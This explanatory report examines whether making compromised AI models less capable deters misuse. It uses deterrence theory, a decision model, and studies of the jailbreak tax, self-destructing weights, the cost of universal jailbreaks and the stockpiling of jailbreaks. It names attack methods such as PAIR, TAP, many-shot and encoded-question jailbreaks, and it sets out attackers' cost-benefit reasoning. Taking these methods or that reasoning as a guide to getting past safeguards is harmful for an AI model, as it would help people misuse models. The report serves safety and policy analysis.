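# Does Making a Compromised AI Model Less Capable Deter Its Misuse?

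## What does it mean to degrade a compromised model, and why might that deter anyone?

Developers train large AI models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. People get around these refusals by talking a model into answering, retraining it until it stops refusing, or obtaining a copy they can run themselves. A model is *compromised* when someone has done any of these things. Most safeguards are meant to prevent compromise. A smaller group of proposals is meant for cases where an attack succeeds, and would leave the attacker with a less capable model. The hope is that fewer people will then think an attack is worthwhile. Critics respond that attackers can just use a different model.

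The refusals guard against serious harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with added safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

An experiment with school arithmetic shows what a degraded model looks like from the attacker's side. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, took Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, and instructed it to refuse mathematics questions. Harmless problems thus stood in for dangerous ones, and the researchers could check every answer. Without the instruction the model solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school word problems. Under an attack named PAIR it began answering again, but its accuracy fell by 91%, which leaves about 8% of its answers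 correct. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, solves 82.1% of the same problems with no attack at all. An attacker who wanted forbidden arithmetic would have beaten the safeguard and come away with worse answers than the free model gives. (Nikolić and colleagues measured both models but did not draw this comparison. The 70B model is also free to download, and plays the guarded model only because they set it up that way.)

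They call the loss a *jailbreak tax* and define it as a fraction of the original accuracy:

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy with no restriction and no attack. JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions where the attack got the model to answer, so failed attacks do not count towards the tax. *Capability loss* is a broader term for the share of normal performance lost after any kind of compromise.

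### Who controls the model afterwards

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. It doesn't change the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers and users reach it through an API (an interface for sending requests over the internet), the developer still controls it after a jailbreak. In its survey of release strategies, *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes the main advantage of this arrangement as the developer's ability to cut off a malicious user at any time. In return, the developer must pay to host the model and monitor its use.

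*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on new data. When a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, the weights stay on the developer's machines. An attacker who holds the weights can fine-tune the model without supervision and remove its refusals altogether. Henderson and colleagues cite GPT-J, an openly released model that someone fine-tuned on posts from the forum 4chan and then deployed to post there. *Tampering* means changing a model's weights or internal workings to strip out safeguards, by fine-tuning or other methods.

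Someone who steals a model's weights has a full working copy, and the developer cannot monitor, limit or shut off its use. The developer of an *open-weight* model gives up the same control deliberately by letting anyone download the weights. Release by agreement falls between an API and open weights. The developer vets applicants once, then gives them the weights under a licence. This spares the developer the cost of running a service, but it relies on every recipient keeping the weights private.

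Meta released its first Llama model by agreement in February 2023, but the arrangement lasted only weeks. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a 4chan member posted a torrent file for the model, the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak, defended its policy of sharing models with researchers, and sent takedown requests to sites that carried copies. Other 4chan members were already claiming to run Llama on their own machines. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that anyone could now download the model, tamper with it and deploy it as they wished.

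Henderson and colleagues took the leak as a reason for safety planning to assume that "eventually model parameters will become generally accessible", and to put a last layer of defence into the weights themselves. One leak is weak evidence for "eventually", especially since Meta had sent Llama to many outsiders. A company that keeps its weights in-house is less likely to suffer a leak. But the episode does show how little a developer can do once a copy is out.

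### Accidental loss and designed loss

Nikolić and colleagues showed that the arithmetic failure in the opening example was an unintended side effect of one method of attack. When they used a simple attack aimed directly at the instruction to refuse, the model answered again with no loss of accuracy, and fine-tuning also largely preserved accuracy. The model still had the ability, so an attacker who runs into this kind of accidental loss can try another method and may get everything back.

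Designed loss comes from a safeguard whose purpose is to cause it. In a *self-destructing model*, the developer has trained the weights so that harmful fine-tuning fails or ruins the model's general abilities. In *model locking*, the weights work poorly without a secret key or are hard to adapt. Both aim to make the loss follow from the compromise itself, whatever method the attacker uses. A developer can also test designed loss before release and tell people about it, which is important for deterrence.

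### Deterrence by denial

Deterrence theory began with crime. Jeremy Bentham supposed that criminals weigh punishment against gain, and proposed the word "determent" (Freedman, introduction to Osinga and Sweijs, eds., 2021). In Freedman's definition, A deters B by convincing B that it will lose more from a step than it can expect to gain. A can do this by threatening *punishment*, which adds to B's loss, or by *denial*, which takes away B's gain. CNAS (2018), a US defence think tank, describes denial as leading an opponent to conclude that an attack is so unlikely to succeed that it is not worth the attempt.

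Punishment is a weak deterrent to people who misuse AI models. In discussing licences, Henderson and colleagues note that the offender may be hard to identify or may live in a country that does not enforce the terms, and that the developer may lack the means to pursue offenders. Freedman similarly argues that in covert and cyber operations, protection built into the target, unlike punishment, does not depend on identifying the culprit.

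Degrading a compromised model is an unusual form of denial because the attack itself succeeds, whereas in the military cases it fails. The jailbreak produces an answer or the thief steals the file, but the attacker is disappointed when they try to use the result.

Deterring misuse is easy to confuse with blocking it. According to *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial strategies, the ability to deny helps fend off attacks and also influences an opponent's calculations before any attack. In *Legacies Worth Considering*, Zilincik (2026) traces confusion about the word "denial" to analysts' failure to separate two traditions, one concerned with coercion and the other with control. Applied to AI models, control would mean that attackers cannot get good results, whatever they believe, and coercion would mean that they consider trying and decide not to. A secret safeguard can give control,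 but it cannot deter attackers because they do not know about it. A rumour of a safeguard that does not exist might deter people for a while, but it would not stop anyone who tried.

Deterrence depends on what attackers believe. In another chapter of Osinga and Sweijs, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation holds that the value of any deterrent step depends entirely on its effect on the target's perceptions. This is a problem for degraded models, because a bad answer may not look bad. In one example from Nikolić and colleagues, a jailbroken model works through a word problem in detail and gets 7 kilograms, when the right answer is 20. Someone who couldn't solve the problem themselves would have no reason to feel discouraged. Judging instructions for a weapon takes far more expertise, so many attackers might not find out that their attack on the model had failed until late, if at all.

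Deterrence is also hard to demonstrate, because it requires evidence that someone held back because of the defence. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly faulted a case study of Israeli missile defence for describing the defences without connecting them to any enemy decision to abandon an attack. Similarly, a laboratory result showing that a tampered model performs badly is evidence of denial, but it doesn't show that anyone stayed away because of it.

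### The case for deterrence, and the objection to it

Henderson and colleagues, a group at Stanford, give an early and clear statement of the hope. The adversary they have in mind has downloaded a model and wants to adapt it to a harmful task. Their goal is to make this so expensive that the adversary "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model", while the model stays useful for legitimate work. (Their method, in a phrase, is to rehearse the adversary's fine-tuning during training and teach the model to resist it.)

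The reasoning is that people want a pretrained model because someone else has already done most of the training. An adversary who starts with one needs less data, because the model can learn a new task from a handful of examples, and less computing power, because it learns faster. Henderson and colleagues want to remove these advantages for harmful tasks only. They test this by comparing the protected model with one that has random weights. The protection succeeds if an adversary with the same examples and the same effort does no better with the protected model than with the random one. They do not promise that it will hold against everyone. They expect adversaries to learn to overcome some techniques, and they present theirs as one layer of protection among several.

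The objection appears in the same paper. Henderson and colleagues observe that restricting access to a model works only if every developer able to train a comparable model agrees to restrict access too. If a single equally capable model is openly available, "malicious actors can simply turn to this alternative".

They raise this objection against access controls but not against their own design, and none of the four limitations they list for self-destructing models concerns other models. The objection seems to apply equally to their design. Their test compares the protected model with random weights, but a real adversary has better options. Someone who would rather start from scratch than fight a self-destructing model would be even more inclined to download an unprotected one. The protected model should therefore be compared with the best *substitute*, meaning another model that the attacker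 could use instead.

The original objection holds only if the substitute is *equally* capable. If the protected model is well ahead of anything openly available, an attacker who switches loses capability, and a critic has to argue that a weaker model would be good enough for the attacker's purpose.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that degrading a compromised model "reduces misuse" may mean fewer attacks on that model, less harm done with it, or less misuse overall. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

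Deterrence by denial directly predicts fewer attacks on this model. In *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Patrick Swan explains denial with the example of a parked car: cameras and anti-theft devices make thieves more likely to turn to easier targets. This is a success for the owner, though thieves may steal just as many cars from the street. Criminologists call the thief's move to another target *displacement*.

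Degrading a compromised model can reduce the harm done with it without deterring anyone, if attackers keep trying but get useless answers. A drop in attacks also doesn't guarantee less harm. If ninety-nine idle experimenters give up but one well-funded group finds a method that doesn't make the model less capable, attacks fall by 99%, but the harm may stay the same.

Whether degradation reduces misuse overall depends on what discouraged attackers do next. In the arithmetic experiment, the attacker who used PAIR lost 91% of the guarded model's ability. If that attacker switches to the free 8B model, accuracy is 82.1%, compared with 93.9% for the unrestricted large model. Degradation has then reduced the attacker's accuracy by only about 13%, and this loss shrinks each time somebody releases a better free model. But school arithmetic is something small models do well. For a task that no openly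 available model can manage, an attacker who gives up on the guarded model has no substitute, so fewer attacks on it would mean less misuse of AI for that task.

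## When would an attack stop being worth the trouble?

Whether degradation deters attackers depends on how much more they would gain from the compromised model than from what they could have without attacking it. A small decision model can illustrate this comparison. The decision model and its numbers were invented for this report.

Let $C$ be the capability of the protected model in normal use, and $d$ the share of it lost when the model is compromised, so a successful attacker gets $(1-d)C$. Let $S$ be the capability of the best substitute, and let $V$ give the value of a capability to the attacker. An attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and $k$ measures the money, time or risk of getting caught that it involves, whether or not it succeeds.

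Suppose the substitute is free, and that attackers can still use it if their attempt fails. Someone who leaves the protected model alone has $V(S)$. Someone who attacks has $V((1-d)C)$ with probability $p$ and $V(S)$ otherwise, and has spent $k$ in both cases. The attack pays when

$$p\,\big[V((1-d)C) - V(S)\big] > k$$

Dividing by $p$ makes this easier to interpret. The compromised model has to beat the substitute by more than $k/p$, the average cost of a success for someone who keeps trying until an attempt works.

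### The same safeguard with and without a substitute

Suppose $C=100$, $S=70$, $p=0.5$ and $k=5$, and value equals capability, so $V(x)=x$. Then $k/p=10$, and the compromised model is worth attacking only if its capability stays above 80. A loss of 20% or more deters the attacker (at exactly 20% they break even). Without a substitute, $S=0$, so the model's capability only has to stay above 10, and deterring the same attacker takes a loss of 90%.

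So a good substitute makes an attacker easier to deter. The objection that attackers can just use another model still matters, because a substitute reduces what deterrence achieves. With a substitute and no degradation, the attacker would have an even chance of a capability of 100 or 70, an average of 85, and deterrence lowers this to 70. Without a substitute, deterrence lowers the average from 50 to zero. A developer who counted only the attacks on its own model would therefore see the quickest success in the case where deterrence reduced attackers' capability the least.

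When the attacker has no substitute ($S=0$), smaller losses are still useful even if they don't deter the attack. A 50% loss cuts the attack's average return from 50 to 25, which is still more than its cost of 5.

For some harmful tasks, face value is a bad assumption about $V$. A plan with only six correct steps out of ten, for example, may be worth nothing. Suppose a task needs a capability of at least 80, and is worth 100 to an attacker who can do it and nothing to one who can't. The substitute, at 70, can't do the task. The intact protected model can, so an attack has an expected return of 50 for a cost of 5. A loss of up to 20% leaves the attacker with 80 or more and changes nothing. With any larger loss, neither the compromised model nor the substitute can do the task, so the harm doesn't happen.

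(It is a coincidence that both examples turn on 20%. In the face-value case the figure comes from the substitute plus the cost of attacking, and doubling $k$ would lower it to 10%. In the other case it comes from the difficulty of the task, and doubling $k$ would leave it alone.)

| Case | Loss needed to deter | Attacker's prospects with no degradation | Prospects once deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
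| Face value, substitute at 70 | 20% | 85 on average | 70 |
| Face value, no substitute | 90% | 50 on average | 0 |
| Task needs 80, substitute at 70 | above 20% | 50% chance of doing the task | cannot do it |
| Task needs 60, substitute at 70 | none | can do the task | can do the task |

The last row is the critic's best case, because a free model is good enough that nobody attacks the protected model, whatever its safeguards. The row above it is the defender's best case, but it is fragile. The protection is unchanged as free models improve from 70 to 79, then disappears when one reaches 80.

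### Hidden and announced losses

The attacker in these examples knows $d$, but a real one has to guess it. If they guess too low, degradation can deny them the benefit of an attack without deterring it. Suppose the true loss is 50% and the attacker believes it is zero. With the substitute at 70, they expect to gain 15 from an attempt that costs 5, so they go ahead. If they succeed, they get a model at 50, which is worse than the free substitute, so they go back to the substitute and have wasted 5.

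Economists have studied the same problem with burglars. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, compares iron bars on a window with a safe inside the house. Burglars may see the bars and go elsewhere, which he calls the diversion effect, and those who break in anyway may take less, which he calls the theft reduction effect. Burglars can't see the safe from the street, so it reduces what they take but not the chance of a break-in.

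In Shavell's model, thieves cannot tell which houses have a safe, but they know from long experience what a typical house yields. They put more effort into burglary until the extra yield no longer justifies the extra effort. If every household buys a safe, the typical yield falls and thieves attempt fewer burglaries. Hidden protection can therefore reduce burglary overall, even though it does not steer thieves away from any particular house.

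Applied to AI models, this suggests that hidden degradation could eventually deter people, once enough of them had been disappointed by compromised models. The analogy is loose in one respect, because Shavell assumes so many houses that no single household affects what thieves expect, while only a few companies build the most capable models and attackers know whose model they are attacking. If one company's compromised models tended to give bad results, attackers who talk to each other would probably learn this about that company, and the degradation would then deter them much as if the company had announced it.

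Hidden and visible precautions also differ in whom they benefit. In Shavell's analysis, households acting on their own spend less on hidden precautions than they would if they all decided together, because each ignores its own small contribution to general deterrence. They may spend too little or too much on visible precautions, because part of the benefit to them comes from diverting burglars to other houses. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, a study of hidden tracking devices in cars, starts from the same contrast. Deadbolts may shift crime to people without them, whereas hidden devices may protect everyone, because criminals don't know who has one. In Hotte and Van Ypersele's *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, hidden protection similarly deters crime in general and reduces the offender's payoff, but it doesn't deter offenders from choosing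 the individual target. Unlike Shavell, they model visible protection as having no effect on the offender's payoff.

A developer that wants fewer attacks on its own model has a reason to announce that the model becomes less capable when compromised. Other developers have a reason to worry about this, because attackers may move to their models. They have less reason to worry if their models are weaker, since attackers would lose capability by switching.

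### Attackers who are misled, persistent or not calculating

The attacker with the hidden 50% loss noticed it and went back to the substitute. An attacker who can't tell wrong answers from right ones would keep using the compromised model, with a capability of 50, when the free substitute offered 70. This is the worst outcome for the attacker in any of the face-value examples with a substitute, and it depends on the attacker not knowing about the loss. Announcing the loss would have deterred the attack and sent the attacker to the better model. A developer may therefore have to choose between reducing the number of attacks and leaving attackers with less capability.

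The kind of attacker a developer faces depends partly on the subject. Nikolić and colleagues mention cybersecurity as a field where researchers can reliably check performance on harmful tasks. Attackers can check it too, since they can see whether a program breaks into the target system. In biology, a check may require a laboratory and weeks of work.

An attacker who can check answers can also make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. In the arithmetic experiment, the jailbroken model got about 8% of its answers right. If that were the chance of a correct answer on every attempt at every question, an attacker who could recognise correct answers would need 28 attempts for a 90% chance of getting one. The true number could be far higher, because a model may get some questions right nearly every time and others never. Still, a large measured loss may be a much smaller obstacle to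 someone who can easily test answers than to someone who gets a single try.

Being able to retry the attack itself doesn't change when a first attempt is worthwhile, provided that attempts are independent and each takes the same resources, because $k/p$ already accounts for failures. But it means that nearly everyone who attacks eventually succeeds.

Reuse changes the condition too. Suppose a jailbreak found once works for ten tasks, each as valuable as the one in the face-value example. The attacker can spread the cost of 10 over all of them, and the compromised model has to beat the substitute by only 1 on each. The loss needed to deter them goes up from 20% to 29%. As the cost per task approaches zero, the figure approaches 30%, at which point the compromised model is exactly as good as the free one. Degradation by itself then has to do all the deterring. (With no substitute, the corresponding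 figure is 100%.)

Since attackers can also switch methods, the relevant $d$ is the smallest loss among the methods available to them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that losses from jailbreaks shrink as models become more capable, and that the strongest adversaries can already avoid these losses almost entirely.

All of this assumes that attackers weigh their gains against the money and effort an attack takes. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) makes that assumption deliberately and limits its analysis to criminals who want money, whom it treats as typical. It also lists attackers with other motives. Curiosity drove early attacks such as the Morris worm. In 1996, hackers with an ideological motive changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice". Others want to disrupt a service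 or steal trade secrets.

Some of these people fit the decision model with a different $V$. An ideological attacker set on one particular act is like the attacker whose task has a minimum. A spy may value a small advantage over the substitute very highly. Curious people fit the model badly because their reward is getting past the safeguard, and they may not care how good the answers are. Degradation would barely reduce their attempts, though they may also do little harm with what they get. People who act on impulse or badly misjudge their chances are the hardest to fit. No announced figure for $d$ will reliably deter them, so the only protection left is the compromised model's poor performance.

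### What an attempt costs

The cost of attacking has some of the most direct evidence of any quantity in the decision model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried to put a price on it in *AI Security Leaderboard*. In July 2026 their organisation, FAR.AI, tested 1,500 combinations of common jailbreak techniques on four leading models, with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. They looked for *universal* jailbreaks, defined as those that work on at least 75% of the requests in one of these domains. An attacker who finds one can reuse it for other tasks in that domain.

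Timm and colleagues searched 1,000 of the combinations at random and found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of $58 and $278 each. These averages understate the cost of a single success, because many of the jailbreaks may be variants of one idea. The researchers therefore estimated the expected spending of an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure it works. They multiplied the price of an attempt by the number of candidates tested and the number of attempts per candidate, with a correction for near-duplicates. The estimates range from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks for Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skips the cheap preliminary tests would pay roughly five to eleven times as much.

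The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, and the tests found none at all for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For these cases, Timm and colleagues give a lower bound on the cost of about $14,200. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a more than hundredfold spread between models.

These figures correspond to $k/p$, since they already include the failed attempts. Suppose a gang expects to make an extra $10,000 by using one of these models instead of a free one. If a reusable jailbreak costs $581, degradation would have to remove about 94% of that advantage before the gang lost interest. If it costs $14,200, the gang has no reason to try even when the compromised model works perfectly. Deterrence therefore has to come from degradation when attacks are cheap. Once they are expensive enough,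 degradation adds little for attackers with modest aims, though it could still matter for those who expect to gain far more than $14,200.

The dollar amounts are rough. Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has their tools, which most people don't. They also left out methods that adapt to the target's responses, so a well-equipped attacker might break the two strongest models for less than the lower bound suggests. They checked whether the answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were correct, so the study estimates the price of getting past the safeguards but not how good the resulting model is.

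The effort an attack takes can also be measured in time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Davies (2025) described testing at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Within six months, the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models, but the testers had broken every system they tried. Needing seven hours of an expert's time would deter a casual user, but an organised group could easily spare it.

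Because some models are harder to compromise than others, an attacker's substitute need not be an open-weight model. Timm and colleagues point out that someone stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model. In the face-value example, suppose the best fallback is a rival company's model with a capability of 90 and safeguards that take almost no effort to break. Attacking the model at 100 would then not be worth the trouble, even if compromising it caused no loss of capability. Few people would attack the best-protected model, but attackers could still use a model with a capability of 90.

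### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

The decision model includes only two options, attacking and not attacking, but an attacker can also wait. A blog post, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, argues that someone with a strong jailbreak may do better to save it until a more capable model comes out. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block, so the attacker may want to use it where they would gain the most.

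The post weighs this against the risk that the jailbreak stops working in the meantime. Let $h$ be its half-life in months, meaning that the chance that it still works halves every $h$ months. Let $t$ be the number of months in which model capability doubles. The post assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to the value of misuse, so that a jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting $\Delta$ months, as a multiple of the value today, is then

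$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{t}\right)$$

Early on, the value of a working jailbreak grows by a large percentage each month. The percentage falls as the value builds up, while the monthly risk of losing the jailbreak stays constant. The best time to use it comes when the two are equal:

$$\Delta^{*} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2} - t\right)$$

The post uses 4.3 months for $t$, based on the research group METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. If the jailbreak's half-life is 12 months, the attacker does best to wait about 13 months before using it. The jailbreak then has only a 47% chance of still working, but is worth four times as much if it does, so waiting raises its expected value by about 90%. If the half-life is under three months, the attacker does best to use it immediately.

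The answer depends heavily on $h$, and the post offers no estimate of it for jailbreaks. For comparison, it cites a median of about five years before anyone discovers and discloses a *zero-day*, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. With that figure, the formula gives a delay of almost seven years, which is implausible in a field that changes this fast. The post also assumes that developers strengthen their safeguards as they discover attacks, but acknowledges that some new models are vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. It says well-funded groups are reasonably likely to be stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence.

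*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyzes when a government should use a secret tool for breaking into an adversary's computers. In the model, the stakes vary unpredictably, and the attacker waits for an occasion important enough to justify the risk of losing the tool. In one example, a die roll sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6, using the tool halves its chance of lasting until the next year, and gains a year away count for 10% less. If an unused tool has only a 10% chance of lasting until the next year, the attacker should use it whatever the roll. If an unused tool is sure to last, the attacker should wait for a roll of 4 or higher. Waiting is most worthwhile when an unused tool is likely to last, using it is likely to expose it, and the largest stakes are rare.

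Axelrod and Iliev add that the stakes hardly change for criminals who sell stolen card details, and that the same may be true of terrorists who simply want to cause harm. These attackers should use what they have as soon as they can and for as long as they can. The jailbreak post reaches the opposite conclusion for criminals because it assumes that the stakes keep rising. It also leaves out the attacker's impatience, and applying Axelrod and Iliev's 10% annual discount shortens the 13-month delay to just under 11 months.

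Neither model includes a substitute for the guarded AI model, which seems a serious omission for jailbreaks. An attacker gains only the guarded model's advantage over free ones. If free models stay a fixed time behind, then under the post's assumption about value, that advantage is the same every year and the attacker has no reason to wait. Waiting still makes sense for a task that no current model can do, but the attacker should then use the jailbreak as soon as a guarded model can do it, before a free one catches up.

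Where attackers do save their jailbreaks for later, a developer may mistake waiting for deterrence, since the developer sees no attacks in either case. The post makes a related point about skilled people who have not bothered with jailbreaks because the models are too weak to be useful to them. In the decision model, $V((1-d)C)$ is still too small for these attackers, and they will appear when $C$ rises, unless $d$ rises with it.

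### Opportunists, experts and the time it takes to find a substitute

A single $p$ and $k$ describe a population of attackers poorly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) divides attackers into *opportunists*, who misuse a model when access is easy, and *sophisticated adversaries*, who have the means to look for alternatives. The paper adds up the benefits and harms over time of four ways of releasing a model: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with hardly any safeguards.

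The open weights have ordinary safeguards, and Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove them and get the full benefit of the model. In the baseline, the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse (30% to 85% in the wider tests) and make the model 13% less useful for defence. Open weights with safeguards then do better than open weights without them, but this can reverse if there is little opportunistic misuse to deter or the safeguards hinder defenders too much.

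In the decision model, Commey's safeguards raise $k$ and lower $p$ for people with little skill, without degrading anything. Degradation that experts could not undo would shrink the benefit that sophisticated adversaries get from the weights, which Commey's safeguards don't do. If experts could undo it, degradation would act like an ordinary safeguard, valuable mostly for deterring opportunists.

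The paper also assumes that getting a substitute takes time. Under controlled access, a sophisticated adversary may steal a model, copy one by training on its answers, buy access through a middleman, or wait for a competitor's release. Commey represents these routes together with a constant rate of 0.95 a year, or an average wait of about 1.05 years. For defenders, the rate is 0.70 a year and the average wait is about 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of the adversaries would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders.

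This puts a time limit on the favourable case in which the task needs 80 and the substitute offers only 70. Commey counts a substitute only if it is *adequate* for the capability the adversary needs, so a model that can find software flaws may not be a substitute for one that can carry out an intrusion by itself. Degrading the protected model prevents the harm only until an adequate substitute appears. On the baseline figures, the safeguard would delay a sophisticated adversary by about a year on average, and would delay opportunists for longer because they mostly use what is easily available.

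All of these values are illustrative, as Commey says repeatedly, and the policy rankings change with the ranges allowed for them. Controlled access is the best policy in 7.7% of the cases tested with narrow ranges and in 32.3% with wide ones. The quantities Commey lists as still unmeasured include how long sophisticated actors need to get an adequate substitute and how many attackers would act only if access were easy.

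Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute for the new model. Restricting the model then does not reduce the state's capability, and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The restriction is justified only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting damage it avoids outweigh what the defenders lose. Degradation on compromise is better than restriction in this case if it leaves normal use intact, because defenders could keep using the model at full strength. But it would not reduce the state's capability either, so any benefit would have to come from limiting people who do not yet have a substitute.

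## How much ability does a jailbroken model lose?

The decision model used invented numbers for $d$, the share of ability that an attacker loses by compromising a model. Two teams have measured it for jailbreaks. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues found losses of up to 92%, and larger models fared no better than smaller ones. In May 2026, a team at Anthropic reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that their most capable model lost only 7.7% on average.

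Both teams report the jailbreak tax, which is the fraction of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% when jailbroken, it has lost 20 percentage points, and the tax is 20/80, or 25%. A weaker model that falls from 50% to 30% has also lost 20 points, but its tax is 40%.

### Harmless questions as stand-ins

Nikolić and colleagues give two reasons why asking a jailbroken model for weapon instructions and judging their quality is a poor test of how much ability it has lost. Few people have the expertise to judge such instructions, and a language model acting as the judge may not have it either. Researchers would also need to compare the instructions with what the same model would have written without its safeguards, and outsiders rarely have access to an unrestricted version.

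They therefore used harmless questions, as in the arithmetic experiment, where they instructed the model to refuse. For other tests, they fine-tuned it to refuse. They also wanted to test the refusals that a developer had trained into a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because Claude does not refuse arithmetic, they had another model rewrite school problems, for example by changing apples to bombs. Claude refused about 93% of the rewritten problems.

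A model might get a problem about bombs wrong just because the wording is odd. To check for this, Nikolić and colleagues rewrote the problems again with unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those that Claude could solve in this form. If Claude then failed the bomb version under a jailbreak, the odd wording was probably not the cause.

### Losses from near zero to 92%

Nikolić and colleagues tried eight attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku and three sizes of Llama 3.1, using five test sets in biology and mathematics. One of the eight, fine-tuning, isn't a jailbreak in the sense used here. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced the models' accuracy only slightly. PAIR and TAP, which reword the request, reduced it the most.

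The loss of ability was not clearly related to how often an attack succeeded. Many-shot jailbreaking preserved accuracy, but in one test it got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. PAIR and TAP got Claude to answer over 99% of the time, and jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%. An attacker therefore can't judge how good the answers are from how readily the model gives them.

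Harder questions didn't consistently make the loss worse either. PAIR cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by more than 80% on the most difficult competition mathematics, but PAIR and TAP both did the most damage on grade-school problems. Most attacks also caused similarly high losses in the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Given these results, a developer might have hoped that the jailbreak tax would last as models improved.

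### Smaller losses in more capable models

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks. Some came from Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, and others from expert testers at British and American government institutes or from published research. Nineteen encode the question in some way, so the model has to decipher it before answering.

The team tested five Claude models, ranging from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. They ran Opus 4.6 again at its maximum thinking setting, which lets it reason at length before answering. For every combination of model, jailbreak and question set, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

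The average jailbreak tax, the share of normal accuracy lost under a jailbreak, was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Haiku lost an average of 20.4 percentage points, and Opus lost 7.1. The table gives normal accuracy, average accuracy under the 28 jailbreaks, and the resulting tax in brackets.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
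| WMDP (hazard-related biology) | 82.2 → 55.1 (33%) | 88.7 → 83.5 (6%) | 89.9 → 87.8 (2%) |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 → 37.5 (30%) | 67.6 → 64.6 (4%) | 66.7 → 66.7 (0%) |
| VCT (virology, text questions only) | 47.9 → 32.7 (32%) | 70.8 → 62.4 (12%) | 71.9 → 67.4 (6%) |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6 → 39.7 (31%) | 75.8 → 62.7 (17%) | 97.0 → 73.2 (25%) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 → 39.1 (39%) | 85.9 → 70.9 (17%) | 92.4 → 87.3 (6%) |

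The headline comparison is between Haiku at its ordinary thinking setting and Opus 4.6 at its maximum. Opus 4.6 has an average tax of about 11.4% at its ordinary setting, so most of the improvement comes from the better model and the rest from the extra thinking.

Nearly two-thirds of the loss that remains at maximum thinking comes from CloningScenarios. The average loss on the other four tests is only about 3.5%. On CloningScenarios, extra thinking raised the model's normal accuracy by 21 points but its jailbroken accuracy by only about 10. The loss on that test therefore rose from 17% to 25%, though the attacker still had a more accurate model than before.

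Whether these losses matter to an attacker depends on the alternatives. With maximum thinking, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range Claude model, did without a jailbreak. Someone choosing between them would lose ability by settling for Sonnet. (Sonnet 4.5 has safeguards of its own, so it is not a free substitute.)

Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to better deciphering. In answers to GPQA Diamond from three of the models, accuracy closely followed success at decoding the question, and Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that don't use a code reduce Haiku's performance considerably, but most reduce the larger models' performance by less than 10%.

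### Reasoning, recall and long tasks

The jailbreak tax was higher on tests that require more reasoning. To estimate how much reasoning each test requires, Zhu and colleagues measured how much a model's normal accuracy improves when it can reason before answering. The gain was about 1 point on WMDP, which mostly tests recall, and about 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks removed 12.0% of accuracy on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

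One possible explanation is that a complicated jailbreak takes up capacity the model needs for the problem, and that small errors then build up from step to step. Zhu and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Earlier work they cite offers some support. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) found that models reason poorly when they have to write their reasoning in a code, even one they can translate accurately.

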